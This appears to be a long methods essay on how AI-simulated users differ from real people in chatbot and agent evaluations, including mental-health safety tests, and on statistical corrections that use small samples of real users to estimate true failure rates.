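In a larger comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the US play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, and tested 31 language models in the same role. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8% of the time, which the researchers call an "easy mode".

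The simulated customers' messages help to explain it. These are the figures for GPT-4o:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the real user typed only a name and a postcode, and later could not say which order it was. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered in full sentences, thanked the agent and finished in three turns.

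Even the human figure may be too high, because the participants were acting out a task with nothing at stake, and the researchers kept only conversations that passed a GPT-5 check, based partly on whether the person had followed the instructions. Real customers are freer to decline the goal. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the simulated user in tests like τ-bench cannot do so, because the designer fixes its willingness in advance.

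Simulated users also rate the agent more generously. Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to rate the same conversations that human participants had rated. It scored the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than the participants did on a three-point scale, and the wish to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. However, it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

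People also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check. They judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations the check counted as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it counted as successes. So a simulated user could reproduce the official success rate exactly without showing how often customers get what they want.

Outside customer service, too, simulated users are easier to deal with than real ones. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) built realsim, a framework based on 1,000 real chatbot conversations in 16 areas, including travel, job applications and mental health. They extracted the user's task from each conversation, had a simulated user pursue it with GPT-4o-mini, and compared the two sets of conversations on eight dimensions, such as emotion, feedback and spelling or grammar errors.

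The simulated users generally caused less friction than real ones. They gave much more positive feedback, expressed joy more often and volunteered more about themselves. They also wrote more. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when it played a generic person and 2,102 when it played a persona written to suit the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes.

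The detailed personas also made simulated users less like real ones in what they revealed about themselves. The total variation distance for these disclosures rose from 58 to 92 percentage points for GPT-5.2, and it rose similarly for the other two models prompted in both ways. Models tend to disclose the biographical details they are given, so adding detail to a persona can make its messages less realistic in a safety test.

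### Behaviours that simulators miss and invent

A simulated population can differ from a real one by lacking common behaviours or by showing behaviours that are rare among real users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) measured both differences in 24 simulators. The researchers took 5,000 real coding conversations and 5,000 real writing conversations from WildChat and had each simulator pursue the same goals as the real users. A language model then described how the user behaved in every conversation, including how they made requests, gave background and reacted to replies. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and compared each cluster's share of the real conversations with its share of the simulated ones.

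Their combined measure of the gap is zero when the shares are identical. Two sets of real users with similar goals had a gap of 0.028 in coding and 0.020 in writing. In coding, the best simulator was Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a gap of 0.246. In writing, the best was UserLM, a small model that its developers trained on real users' messages, with a gap of 0.411. That figure may understate UserLM's gap because its training data also came from WildChat. Bigger models did not consistently have smaller gaps.

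When simulating users in coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro was good at asking for alternatives and rejecting proposed solutions. It failed to reproduce terse, businesslike users who gave orders, and it invented enthusiastic ones who exchanged greetings and thanked the chatbot profusely.

Mixing simulators can help if they have different faults. When the researchers randomly chose between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation, the gap between simulated and real users in coding fell to 0.226, from 0.246 and 0.248 for the models alone. But mixing Gemma 4 31B with Claude Haiku 4.5, which behave similarly, gave a gap of 0.346, worse than Gemma's 0.297 alone. Even the best mixture's gap was about eight times the gap between the two sets of real users.

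Poststratification could in principle go further by treating the clusters as cells. As a hypothetical example, if half of real users were terse but only 10% of simulated ones were, each terse conversation would get a weight of 5 and each of the others a weight of 0.56. This would restore the right mix but reduce the effective sample size to 36% of the number of conversations. Behaviours that simulated users show but real users almost never do would get a weight near zero. Behaviours that the simulator never produces would still be missing.

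Part of a user's behaviour is a reaction to the chatbot. For example, people complain more to a chatbot that makes more mistakes. If an evaluator uses the share of complaints in one chatbot's logs to weight the results for a better chatbot, the weights will overrepresent conversations that went badly. It is safer to weight by features that are set before the chatbot replies, such as the length and openness of the user's first message.

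### Sounding human and reproducing outcomes

The simplest way to make a simulated user more realistic is to describe the desired behaviour in its instructions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. Polite phrases fell from 44% of messages to 28%, closer to the 11% among people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% among people, and emotional language became rarer instead of more common. The calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues also got mixed results when they told the simulated customer to be less polite. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English.

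Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, distinguish fidelity (how closely the dialogue resembles human dialogue) from outcome calibration (whether the agent succeeds and fails as it does with people). Their method, CUE, learns from a large collection of real and role-played conversations. It compresses a user's behaviour in a conversation into a list of numbers, then turns those numbers into written instructions that any language model can follow. CUE can imitate a particular user or generate new ones.

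CUE was tested on 483 of the human conversations from the airline and retail study, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time. For comparison, the same language models were run without a persona and with two other persona methods. PPol searches for instructions that produce realistic behaviour, and RealUserSim extracts personas from real conversations. In the table, a lower detection score means that an AI judge found it harder to tell the simulated user from a person. The success error is the gap between the simulated and human success rates.

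| Method | GPT-5.4 Mini: detection | GPT-5.4 Mini: success error | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite: detection | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite: success error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.44 | 9 points | 0.38 | 21 points |
| PPol | 0.09 | 22 points | 0.17 | 34 points |
| RealUserSim | 0.24 | 11 points | 0.32 | 32 points |
| CUE | 0.18 | 9 points | 0.14 | 12 points |

With GPT-5.4 Mini, PPol sounded the most human but had the largest error in success rate. The version without a persona was the easiest to detect, but its success rate was as accurate as CUE's. CUE did well on both measures with Gemini, so a method can be both realistic and accurate. With a third model, Llama 3.1 8B, every persona method, including CUE, made the success rate less accurate. Kantharuban and Mueller recommend checking outcomes directly instead of inferring them from realism.

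A simulation can match the success rate of real conversations even if its conversations fail for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. In the human failures, the user was usually the source of the problem, misunderstanding instructions or following them only in part. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's execution and neglect how it handles confused customers.

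Another approach is to train a model to play users. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained one on human conversations and on people's reports of why they sent each message. They then rewarded it for showing difficult behaviours at suitable moments. The 13 behaviours included withholding its criteria, changing its demands and refusing to clarify. On a measure of how closely simulated conversations match human ones, the 9-billion-parameter version scored 94.0, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5.

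Phan and colleagues also report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of τ-bench conversations with people, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when one of three leading general-purpose models played the user. With specially trained simulators, including MIMESIS, the success rate was within 10.3 points of the human rate. However, Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured the same 63.6% human rate with the older GPT-5.2 as the agent. If the figure comes from their study, part of the gap exists because GPT-5.5 is a better agent than GPT-5.2, not because simulated users are easier.

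The reward in MIMESIS depends on whether a difficult behaviour appears naturally and fits the situation, not on how common it is among real users. An evaluator who wants to estimate a rate for real users still has to find out how many of them hide their criteria or refuse to clarify, and weight the conversations to match.

### Testing the measures of realism

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether measures of realism could detect a bad simulator. They introduced ten faults into simulated users who were working with an agent on websites, documents and other products. The faults included approving broken work, favouring one agent, pursuing a different goal and stopping too early. The researchers then checked whether each measure scored the faulty conversations lower than matching ones without the fault.

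Of four earlier sets of measures, two detected six of the ten faults, one detected five and one detected none. None of the four detected when a simulated user favoured a particular agent, although this changed the agents' rankings. Some scores rose when simulated users approved broken work. In one of the four sets, the best measure scored the sound group of simulated users above the faulty group in only about 1% of comparisons.

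The researchers' own set of measures detected all ten faults, but the researchers also chose the faults, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. One part of the set compares simulated users with real ones as a group, and its scores improved when conversations stopped too early, because the simulated users normally talked for longer than real ones. The measures were also poor at picking out individual bad conversations. At a threshold strict enough to reject 95% of the faulty conversations, the best measure kept only 10% of the sound ones.

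Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, checking whether each simulator ranked nine agents in the same order as real users' reactions did. The best simulator had a rank correlation of 0.67, meaning it put about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order. A simulator built on Claude Sonnet 5 matched real behaviour better but got only about 26 pairs right. MIMESIS had the lowest overall score of the six despite its excellent results in its developers' own tests, so a simulator's rating can evidently depend heavily on the measure used.

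Even a realistic simulated user may judge replies poorly. In one example, a simulated user asked for a logo and banner for a video channel. One agent produced the image files, and another only supplied text to paste into an image generator, but the simulated user called both results "perfect". A safety test that relied on the user's reaction could similarly record a harmful reply as satisfactory, so the judge should assess the reply itself.

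### Simulated users in distress

*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), which evaluates AI systems that interview psychiatric patients, treats the simulated patient as part of the measuring instrument. The patient's answers determine how much evidence the interviewer gets and how hard it is to obtain. A test for suicide risk is likewise easier for a chatbot if the user describes the danger in clear, complete sentences.

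The figures on message length show how much this could matter. Suppose a chatbot misses a sign of risk in 20% of messages with three words or fewer and in 2% of longer ones. (These two rates are invented.) If people in distress wrote as many short messages as the customers did, the chatbot would miss

0.29 × 20% + 0.71 × 2% = 7.2%

With GPT-4o as the user, about 1% of messages would be short, so the overall miss rate would be 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 2% = 2.2%. Weighting by message length would correct this on average, but 1,000 simulated messages would include only about ten short ones. The 20% miss rate for short messages would then have a standard error of 12.6 points, which would add 3.7 points of uncertainty to a weighted rate of 7.2%. Writing personas that send short messages would work better than weighting.

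Cooperative simulated users can hide failures in a similar way. If a simulated user thanks the chatbot for a helpline number and says goodbye, the conversation doesn't show how the chatbot would respond to someone who called the number useless and kept talking. Real users who do this may be the ones most likely to get a harmful reply.

Safety tests do not necessarily understate harm. Customer-service tests tell the simulated user to complete an ordinary task, whereas SIM-VAIL's profiles were instructed to bring out failures and may persist longer than most real people. A user's openness can also make a model's responses more or less safe. In MIRROR-Eval, an explicit plan for suicide made GPT-5.5 safer and Grok 4.3 less safe. Some simulators inflate success in customer service by 14 to 21 points, but those figures cannot be used to estimate the size or direction of the error in a mental-health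 test.

Comparisons with people in distress are more relevant here, but they mostly measure how the simulated person behaves, not how often a chatbot fails them. *PSI-Bench* (2026) scores simulated patients with depression by how closely they match a human reference, and its scores agree strongly with mental health professionals' judgements. The 1,000 real conversations in realsim include 62 about mental health, but Liu and colleagues excluded conversations that WildChat marks as toxic. They also required at least four turns on a single task, so the 62 would not include someone in crisis who sends two messages and leaves.

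The nearest evidence on young users comes from tutoring. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes interviews with teachers who had tutored simulated students. The students used equally complex language whatever their supposed level, and they showed little emotional response. If a simulated 13-year-old writes like this, a chatbot might not recognise that it is talking to a child, and the test would then measure how the chatbot treats an articulate adult. The same paper notes that most research assumes, without testing, that a simulated user stays equally realistic throughout a conversation. That assumption matters most in long conversations, where SIM-VAIL found the most concerning replies.

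## Correcting the estimate with a small sample of real users

An evaluator can correct a simulated failure rate by measuring how far it is from the real one. To do this, the evaluator needs a small set of outcomes from real people, called a calibration sample, and a simulated outcome for each of those people.

### Adding the average gap

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 user profiles at random from the target population and simulates a conversation for each. The chatbot fails in 8% of them. The evaluator also draws a separate random sample of 200 real users, and the chatbot fails 11% of these. Finally, the evaluator writes a persona for each of the 200 and runs it on the same chatbot, which fails 7% of these personas. (The figures are invented.) The real rate in the calibration sample is 4 percentage points above the simulated one, so the evaluator adds 4 points to the simulated rate for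 the population:

8% + (11% − 7%) = 12%

The estimate is higher than the 11% among real users because the 200 seem slightly easier to serve than the whole population. Their personas met failures 7% of the time, compared with 8% for the 1,000.

The estimate is right on average no matter how poor the personas are. If every simulated rate were 5 points higher, the calculation would be 13% + (11% − 12%), which is still 12%. The correction also accounts for the judge's errors if clinicians score the real conversations and a language model scores the simulated ones, because the gap then includes both the judge's errors and the personas'.

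Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) traces it to Claes Cassel, Carl-Erik Särndal and Jan Wretman in 1976. Machine-learning researchers call it prediction-powered inference (PPI), after *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which acknowledges the survey origin and extends the idea to quantities other than averages.

A later version, PPI++, lets the analyst choose how much to rely on the simulation. It starts from the real average and adds a fraction λ of the difference between the two simulated averages:

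11% + λ × (8% − 7%)

With λ = 1 this gives the 12% above, and with λ = 0 it doesn't use the personas and gives 11%. The best λ depends on how closely real and simulated outcomes correlate across people. It is near 1 when the simulated outcomes are accurate and near 0 when they are useless. Mozer shows that PPI++ also has an older equivalent in survey statistics, the generalised regression estimator.

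### How much precision the personas add

The real average is already unbiased if the 200 users are a random sample. What the personas can add is precision. Hou and Wang give the variance of the corrected estimate for *n* real outcomes and *M* further profiles as

(variance of real − λ × simulated outcomes) / *n* + λ² × (variance of simulated outcomes) / *M*

In Hou and Wang's example there are 100 human outcomes and 900 further profiles. The human outcomes have a variance of 0.25, the simulated ones have a variance of 0.09, and the covariance between them is 0.09. The best λ is 0.9, which gives

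(0.25 − 0.162 + 0.0729) / 100 + 0.0729 / 900 = 0.00169

The human outcomes alone would give a variance of 0.25 / 100 = 0.0025, which is 48% higher than the corrected estimate's 0.00169. To match the corrected estimate without personas, a researcher would need 0.25 / 0.00169, or about 148 people.

The gain of 48 people depends on the inputs, which imply a correlation of 0.6 between real and simulated outcomes. The same formula gives much smaller gains for weaker correlations:

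| Correlation between real and simulated outcomes | 100 human outcomes are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101 |
| 0.2 | 104 |
| 0.4 | 117 |
| 0.6 | 148 |
| 0.8 | 236 |

Even perfect personas can't reach a high correlation if the chatbot's behaviour varies by chance. In the earlier example, the chatbot fails half of the users in acute crisis 5% of the time and the other half 35% of the time. If each persona had exactly the same failure rate as its real counterpart, one real conversation and one simulated conversation would still have a correlation of only 0.14, because chance affects each outcome separately. 100 real outcomes combined with the simulations would then be as informative as 102 real outcomes alone. Averaging many runs of each persona removes the chance variation from the simulated results and raises the 102 to 114. Hou and Wang point out that these extra runs don't count towards the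 900, which have to be different profiles.

Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, fed all of a model's repeated answers into a learned correction. It predicted human answers better than a correction given only one answer. However, their method predicts answers and does not provide a confidence interval for a population rate.

### One correction for each outcome and group

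A correction applies only to the outcome the evaluator measured. If personas understate by 3 points how often a chatbot encourages self-harm, the evaluator can't assume the same error in how often it fails to mention a helpline. The correction also requires the simulator, the judge and the chatbot to stay the same. Mozer warns that providers often update language models without notice, so a correction based on one version of a judge may be wrong for conversations that a later version scored.

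The calibration sample and the larger set of profiles must describe the same population. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) adapts PPI to weighted surveys. Its method requires that both sets measure people's characteristics in compatible ways and that each set's weights suit how it was sampled. For a persona test, this means poststratifying both the simulated outcomes and the gaps to the same population table.

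Applying the same correction to everyone can leave comparisons between groups badly wrong. Suppose the personas understate the failure rate by 2 points for adults and 10 points for teenagers, and the calibration sample has equal numbers of both. The average gap between personas and real users is then 6 points. Adding 6 to both rates makes the adult rate 4 points too high and the teenage rate 4 points too low, so the difference between them is still off by 8 points, as it was before the correction. Mozer proves that a larger calibration sample doesn't reduce this error. The remedy is to calculate the gap separately for each group and correct each rate by its own gap.

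Estimating the gap separately for each group is noisier because each estimate uses fewer people. An evaluator with little data can partially pool the estimates. The evaluator can also choose whom to recruit using Neyman allocation, but based on how much the gap between real and simulated outcomes varies within each group. The largest samples should go to large groups where this gap varies most.

### When the real users are not a random sample

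Participants in a user study are usually volunteers, and some drop out, so they may not represent all users. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, examined this problem for people who rate chatbot conversations, with language models playing personas of the raters. They simulated unrepresentative raters who skipped some conversations, and checked how often 95% intervals contained the true average rating.

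| Method | Artificial data | Helpfulness ratings (PRISM) | Harmfulness ratings (DICES) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| Doubly robust | 100% | 93% | 86% |

PPI++ failed almost completely because it assumes that the real sample comes from the target population and that ratings go missing completely at random, regardless of the rater or the content of the conversation. The conversations in PRISM and DICES were real, but GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings for PRISM, so DICES is the more realistic test. Its dropout was also realistic, because DICES had excluded 19 of its 123 raters for failing attention checks.

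The doubly robust method uses two models. One predicts the human outcome from a person's characteristics and the simulated outcome, and the other estimates how likely each kind of person was to end up in the sample. The method averages the predictions over the target population, then adds the prediction errors from the real sample, giving more weight to people whom the sample underrepresents. Hou and Wang show that its bias is the average of

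(1 − true chance of inclusion / modelled chance) × (predicted outcome − real outcome)

The bias is a product of the two models' errors, so it is zero if either model is right. If both are somewhat wrong, the bias is only a fraction of the error in the predicted failure rate. For example, if everyone's true chance of inclusion is 20% but the model estimates 25%, and the predicted failure rate is 5 points too high, the bias is (1 − 20/25) × 5, or 1 point.

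To estimate the chance of inclusion, a researcher needs to know who was invited as well as who took part. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) gives the example of a company that surveys 200 customers. If the company has a record of everyone it invited, including their characteristics and simulated answers, it may be able to correct for those who declined. If it buys a ready-made panel of 200 people who match its customers, it has no record of who refused and cannot make this correction. The paper's procedure decides, for each group of customers, whether to trust the simulation, correct it or abandon it.

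Even a complete record is not enough if taking part depends on the outcome itself. When Tigre and Souto simulated this, 95% intervals contained the true value at most 0.2% of the time. This is a clear risk in a chatbot study, because people who received a harmful reply may be the least willing to share the conversation. An evaluator who suspects this can only state how large the resulting error might be, as with the limits on response error described earlier.

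### What 100 human answers achieved

In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested the correction on three US survey questions, about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. They simulated respondents in four ways. Two prompted the model with either demographics alone or a persona that a model wrote from each person's earlier answers. The other two fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on earlier survey answers. They then corrected the results with 100 human answers. Bias here is the error as a percentage of the true average.

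| Method | Bias without correction | Bias after tuned correction | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic prompts | 56% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Personas from earlier answers | 51% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the same survey | 35% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning on other opinion surveys | 86% | 3.5% | 1.3% |

Krsteski and colleagues summarise their results as a bias of 24–86% from simulation alone and below 5% after correction. But the 24% comes from a baseline that used people's previous answers or random ones instead of a language model, and the corrected persona method has a bias slightly above 5%. The largest gain in effective sample size was 14%, for personas on the diet question, which makes a sample of 100 people as informative as one of 114.

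The tuned λ averaged 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates relied mostly on the 100 human answers. The drop in bias is therefore weaker evidence of the simulations' quality than it seems. With λ fixed at 1, the effective sample size fell by 32–43% on average, and discarding the simulated answers would have been better. The models were small or old, such as Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, and newer ones might justify a larger λ.

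The diet survey also shows that a single correction can make the estimate for a group worse. When Krsteski and colleagues applied the same correction to everyone, bias fell in six of the seven groups they checked. Among men, it fell from 13.9% to 8.7%, but among women it rose from 4.6% to 7.3%.

### Whether to spend human answers on training

Real answers can also help improve the simulation before its estimate is corrected. Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 human answers to the diet question between fine-tuning and correction. Bias was lowest with 20% for fine-tuning and 80% for correction. Using more for fine-tuning tended to increase precision but also bias and uncertainty. They recommend keeping 60–80% for correction but note that the best split will vary. The same answers can't be used for both, because a model will look more accurate on the answers it was fine-tuned on than it is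 on other people's.

*Beyond the Mean*, which used a small pilot sample from a survey on COVID-19 misinformation, found that fine-tuning did better than prompting or PPI on nearly all of its measures, including how well the simulation reproduced individuals' answers and the relationships between them. The two findings are compatible because they concern different goals. PPI corrects one number without changing the simulated answers, so a researcher who wants realistic individuals has to change the model. Estimating a defensible failure rate still requires real outcomes that were not used in training.

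The same choice arises with conversations. *AutoSim* (2026) simulates users of a conversational search engine. With prompting alone, the simulated user received a relevant passage on 57% of the turns where real users found none, which made the search engine look better than it was. Fine-tuning on real users made the estimate more accurate, and a person reading whole dialogues could no longer tell the simulated users from real ones. A better simulator leaves less error to correct, but measuring the remaining error still requires new outcomes from real users.

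### Counting a simulation as extra respondents

A simpler way to combine the two sources is to take a weighted average. Hou and Wang consider a survey estimate with a standard error of 5 points and a simulated estimate with a standard error of 1 point and a bias of 10 points. Someone who ignored the bias would give the simulation 96% of the weight. Accounting for the bias reduces the best weight for the simulation to 20%.

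*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* expresses this weight as a number of people. In Hou and Wang's example, the simulation's typical error is about the same as that of a random sample of 25 people, so it counts as 25 respondents alongside the survey's 100. In general, adding a simulation worth *r* respondents to *n* real ones gives an estimate worth *n* + *r* respondents. Across 961 questions from older surveys, 16 language models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents each. On 250 questions from polls conducted in October and November 2026, after the models were trained, they were worth between 7 and 49. Combining all 16 models on the older surveys was worth only 25 respondents, because the models made largely the same mistakes.

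Unlike the difference estimator, this average doesn't remove the bias on the question at hand. It relies on the model's typical error on similar questions, but the error on a particular question can be much larger. The worst tenth of questions caused half of the best model's total squared error. The study therefore advises keeping full human samples for high-stakes questions and for groups that are underrepresented online. Much of safety testing involves such questions or groups. A chatbot evaluator would also need simulated and real failure rates from many earlier tests to estimate how informative a simulation is.

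The study's results for subgroups are more encouraging. Without any real answers, the best model was as useful as a sample of 27 real members of a subgroup. Including the real result for the whole population in its prompt raised this to 163. Adding the simulated difference between the subgroup and the whole population to the real overall result achieved most of this improvement (116). For example, if a chatbot fails 3% of real users overall, 5% of all personas and 9% of teenage personas, the estimate for teenagers is 3% + (9% − 5%) = 7%. This method cancels errors that all groups share, but it would keep the exaggerated differences between groups that many simulations produce.

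### Kim's preregistered comparison

Most studies of simulated respondents compare them with real answers or with no correction, rather than with the established methods for small groups. Kim made that comparison on the Korea Media Panel Survey, and registered the design, the methods and the rule for declaring a winner before running it. Kim had already analysed the data and run a pilot with 100 respondents, which informed the predictions.

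The survey's 2024 wave covers 8,675 people. Kim divided them into 14 groups by sex and age band, and estimated the share of each group that used services such as video streaming, messaging apps and paid subscriptions. Kim tested the methods on random samples of about 50, 100, 200, 400 or 800 people, drawing 200 samples of each size, and treated the full survey as the truth. Kim also tested them with one group missing from the sample, and by using 2024 data to estimate 2025 results.

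The ten methods fall into three sets:

| Information used | Methods |
|---|---|
| Current sample only | Separate estimates for each group; raking; regression on age and sex; MRP; shrinkage towards the overall average; the overall average for every group |
| Earlier survey wave | Earlier result unchanged; earlier result updated with the current sample |
| Personas | Simulated rates after a bias correction; simulated rates updated with the current sample |

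For the personas, Kim used answers that Google's Gemini and LG's EXAONE had given in an earlier study, and kept the two models separate.

At every sample size, MRP was the most accurate of the methods that used only the current sample. Its average error fell from 8.8 points with 50 people to 3.0 with 800. With 100 people, it was as accurate as separate estimates from about 384 people. Separate estimates were still less accurate than MRP with 800 people, although Kim had predicted that they would match it at between 200 and 400.

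With a sample of 50 people, the corrected personas were as accurate as separate estimates from about 3.5 times as many people. With 400, they were less accurate than separate estimates from the same sample, because the correction was too simple to remove all of the bias.

Reusing the previous survey wave, without any new data, was more useful than the personas. Its average error was 3.7 points, which no other method matched with samples of 50 or 100. But that wave had 9,699 respondents, and when Kim cut it down to the size of the current sample, MRP did better at every sample size.

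### Three ways to attach simulated data

The personas should be most valuable for a group that the real sample missed entirely. Kim compared three ways of using them there.

Using the simulated rate as a fixed prior, or starting point, did not improve the estimate for a group missing from the sample. Suppose the prior for a group is 30% and counts as 20 people. If the sample has 10 people from that group and 6 of them use the service, the updated estimate is (6 + 0.3 × 20) / (10 + 20) = 40%. If the sample has nobody from the group, the estimate stays at 30%, because data from the other groups don't affect it. With EXAONE's personas, the average error was 14.4 points whether the sample had 50 people or 800. Giving the missing group the overall average was more accurate, with an average error of 12.1 points for a sample of 800.

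A bias correction uses the groups in the sample to estimate how far off the simulated rates are at different ages, then applies the same pattern to the missing group. With 50 people, this reduced the error to 9.5 points. But estimating the correction adds noise, so the correction helps only if the bias is large. When Kim applied the same kind of correction to the previous survey wave, where the estimate was already accurate, the error rose from 3.7 to 5.6 points with 100 people. The correction didn't help until the sample reached 800 people, and then only slightly.

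The most successful approach added the simulated rates to the MRP model as a predictor, alongside age and sex. The model uses the observed groups to estimate how strongly the simulated rates relate to the real ones, then applies that relationship to the missing group. The table shows the average error for a missing group when the sample has 50 people.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Personas as a fixed prior (EXAONE) | 14.4 points |
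| MRP | 11.1 points |
| MRP with EXAONE's personas as a predictor | 10.3 points |
| A stronger version of MRP, without personas | 9.9 points |
| Personas with a bias correction (EXAONE) | 9.5 points |
| MRP with Gemini's personas as a predictor | 8.3 points |

The predictor result is exploratory because Kim built that model, and the stronger version of MRP, after seeing the registered results. With Gemini's personas, the predictor beat the registered MRP at every sample size, but its advantage shrank from 2.8 points with 50 people to 0.9 with 800. Gemini made the better predictor even though EXAONE gave better bias-corrected estimates. A predictor only has to show which groups are higher or lower than others, since the model rescales it and corrects its overall level.

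In 40 registered comparisons on missing groups, the personas did better than MRP or the simpler shrinkage method 10 times and worse 22 times, with no clear difference in the other 8. This is partly because the persona collection contains nobody under 19. Without the two groups aged 10 to 19, the bias-corrected personas beat MRP by 2.5 points with a sample of 50 people, but their lead over the stronger version of MRP was too small to distinguish from chance.

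The margins of error were also too narrow. Depending on the method and setting, 95% intervals contained the true value between 52% and 91% of the time. For MRP with every group in the sample, this coverage fell from 86% with 50 people to 82% with 800, because a larger sample narrowed the interval without removing the model's bias. MRP's coverage was lowest, at 68%, for rates closest to 0% or 100%. Failure rates in safety tests are usually close to 0%, so an evaluator should check coverage by simulation before relying on the intervals.

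The earlier study by Kim and Cho had suggested a larger role for personas. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, correcting the personas with 30% of the real survey reduced the average error from 18.3 to 4.9 points for Gemini and from 15.1 to 4.4 for EXAONE. But the same 30% of the survey gave an error of 3.6 points without any personas. The corrected personas' advantage over a shrinkage method that used only real data was at most 2.3 points, and it disappeared once there were roughly 250 to 860 real answers. A correction from one year also did worse the next year than simple estimates from real data, which is a reason to be cautious about reusing a correction for a new version of a chatbot.

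### Real outcomes for a safety evaluation

In a safety evaluation, the real outcome is a judgement of how the chatbot treated an actual person, for example whether a clinician finds a harmful reply in the conversation. An evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the outcome, the chatbot version and the population table.
2. Draw a random sample of real users or conversations from as many cells as possible, and record everyone invited.
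3. Run a persona with the same characteristics as each real user on the same version of the chatbot, and score both conversations.
4. Calculate the gap in each cell, partially pooling the gaps where data are scarce.
5. Choose λ from the data, and compare the result with an estimate from the real outcomes alone.

Transcripts that users agree to share are the most direct source. They come from real situations, and researchers can ask for the details that a persona needs. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a way to match simulated conversations closely to real ones by starting each with the real user's first message, though the two still diverge later if the replies differ. An evaluator who does this also needs real first messages for the larger set of simulated conversations, since a gap measured with real openings doesn't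 apply to conversations with invented ones.

A company can also draw on its own logs, if its privacy rules and users' consent allow it. Signs of crisis are rare, so random sampling finds few relevant cases. At the 1.0% rate that clinicians found in conversations with Ash, they would have to read about 10,000 conversations to find 100 with suicidal or self-injury content. Suppose instead that a detector flags 1,000 of 100,000 conversations, and clinicians read half of the flagged ones and one in 100 of the rest. Each gap from a flagged conversation then gets a weight of 2, and each gap from the rest gets a weight of 100. The weighted gaps represent all 100,000 conversations, although the clinicians read only 1,490. However, a single failure that the detector missed will move the estimate a lot, because it counts 100 times.

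User studies can cover ordinary, low-risk conversations. Volunteers might ask a chatbot about sleep, exam stress or a disagreement with a friend, with a researcher available if the conversation goes badly. Such a study could measure how often people send very short messages or push back, and whether the chatbot fails them more often than it fails matching personas.

These groups matter most for the overall rate. In the earlier test with three levels of distress, the weighted failure rate was 1.18%, and users in no distress made up 97% of the population. Suppose a study of 500 such users finds failures in 2% of conversations, compared with 1% for their personas. Correcting only this group gives

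0.97 × 2% + 0.028 × 6% + 0.002 × 20% = 2.15%

The study also shows why an evaluator should not fix λ at 1. If a person's real and simulated outcomes are unrelated, the 1-point gap has a standard error of 0.77 points, while the real rate of 2% has a standard error of 0.63 points. The real rate alone is then the better estimate, and personas are useful mainly for the groups that the study didn't reach.

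### When recruiting people in crisis would be unethical

Nobody should send people in acute crisis to a chatbot to count how often it harms them. If the failure rate estimated from personas is 20%, a study of 100 such people would probably produce about 20 failures, any of which could be serious. Having a clinician ready to step in would reduce the danger, but it would also change the conversations researchers want to observe.

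Reviewing past conversations avoids this problem because it exposes nobody to a new risk from the chatbot. Researchers can ask for permission once the person is safe, remove identifying details and have clinicians score the conversations. The sample will still leave out people who died, who stopped using the chatbot or who don't want to revisit the conversation, and all three may be related to how the chatbot behaved. Tigre and Souto's correction could not repair this kind of missing data.

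People who have recovered from a crisis, and clinicians who treat people in crisis, can also rewrite a persona's messages to sound less articulate or less open. This may make the simulation more realistic, but it doesn't provide a real outcome, so an evaluator can't use it to calculate a gap.

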